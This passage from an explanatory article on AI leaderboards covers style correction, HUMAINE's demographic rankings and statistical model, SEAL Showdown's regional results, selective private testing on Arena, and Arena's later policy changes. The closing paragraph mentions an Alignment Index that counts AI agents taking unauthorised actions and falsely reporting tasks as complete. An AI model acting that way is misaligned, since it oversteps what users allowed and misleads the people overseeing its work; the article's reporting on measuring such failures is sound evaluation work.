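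Whether to correct a ranking for style also depends on what the ranking is for. A user can ask for a shorter answer, and a developer can set a model's style with a standing instruction, but instructions can't make a model know more. Someone looking for the most capable model should therefore want style held constant. A company choosing a chatbot for customers who will never change its settings may care about its default style, in which case the uncorrected ranking is more useful.

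For a disputed trait, researchers could check whether voters still prefer it once they have better information. Voters who abandon a confident answer on learning that it is wrong were misled by its confidence, whereas those who see the same content with and without headings and still choose the version with headings simply like them. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of this kind for length and Markdown. Loading time would be a good trait to test on Showdown, since its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suspects that they take the wait as a sign of careful thought.

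### Rankings for different groups of voters

A pooled ranking can also hide disagreement between voters. The Arena's users are anonymous and choose to take part, so we can't tell from its votes which groups disagree. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduces a leaderboard called HUMAINE to measure this disagreement. The three researchers work at Prolific, which recruits study participants, and they recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared the models.

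Their statistical model gives each of the 28 AI models an overall strength θ and adjusts it for the voter's groups. For a voter comparing A and B,

η = θ_A − θ_B + (u_A − u_B)/√3,

P(A wins) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η)/Z.

Here u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, ν sets how common ties are, and Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 overall, but A's adjustment for voters aged 55 and over is 0.3 lower than B's. If their other adjustments are equal, η = 0.1 − 0.3/√3 = −0.07, and B leads among these older voters. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share of the census population, so that a group's influence doesn't depend on how many of its members took part.

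Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age divided voters most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

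Some of this movement must be noise. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of about 130 to 190 per model, and many models in the lower half of the ranking are statistically indistinguishable. But noise affects every kind of group, so it doesn't easily explain why age matters almost twice as much as politics. In a later update with nearly 27,000 participants, Prolific again found that age was the largest source of disagreement.

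Participants also judged four separate qualities. Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge a model's safety, so a high rank on a general leaderboard is little evidence that a model is safe.

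Showdown covers more of the world, with users in over 100 countries, according to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025). ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first place on the other continents. Gemini was also tied with them in Africa and Oceania, and among users over 50.

These ties need careful interpretation because Showdown ranks a model by counting the rivals that clearly beat it. With fewer votes, the margins of error widen and more models share first place. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users, at 8.6% and 2.1% of the total. Gemini may have tied there because voters like it more, or because there were too few votes to show that a rival clearly beat it. The result for older users is more credible because HUMAINE also found that Gemini's standing improved with users' age.

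Neither leaderboard shows why the groups differ. Older people may dislike something about Magistral's style, or they may ask about subjects that it handles badly. HUMAINE's data are public, so researchers could find out by scoring the same list of traits for each age group, separately by topic.

### Problems that leave no trace in the votes

Rule inference uses prompts, responses and votes, so it can't detect problems that don't show up in that data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes several such problems on the Arena. Some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best score. Companies with proprietary models received more of the Arena's data than developers of open models did, and the Arena retired many models without announcing it.

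Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the published score, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. An audit of the published version's votes would find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in the nine unpublished scores.

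*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions anonymously. Arena privately shares the results and conversation data with them. If a company then releases one of the models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but not any advantage from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. For models that appear on the site shortly before their public release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes a model if they turn out to differ. That rule addresses the kind of mismatch seen with Llama 4 Maverick.

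Arena has also changed how it counts votes. It gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, so popular pairings don't dominate the regression. It limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations where users try to get a model to reveal its name. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

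Outsiders can check part of Arena's work. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* released the ranking code, and Arena publishes a fraction of its conversations. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes one release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Anyone can infer rules from such data, including a company that wants to train a model to follow them. Scale AI avoids that risk by withholding the votes behind Showdown's rankings, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing what its users reward.

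Some of Arena's newest rankings depend less on votes. Since June 2026, Agent Arena has ranked models on tasks they carry out with tools, based partly on what happens during the work, such as how often the user has to correct the model. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. People can read these scoring rules and find faults in them directly. One score measured how quickly a model recovered from its errors on the command line, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena replaced it on 12 October with a count of errors per command.
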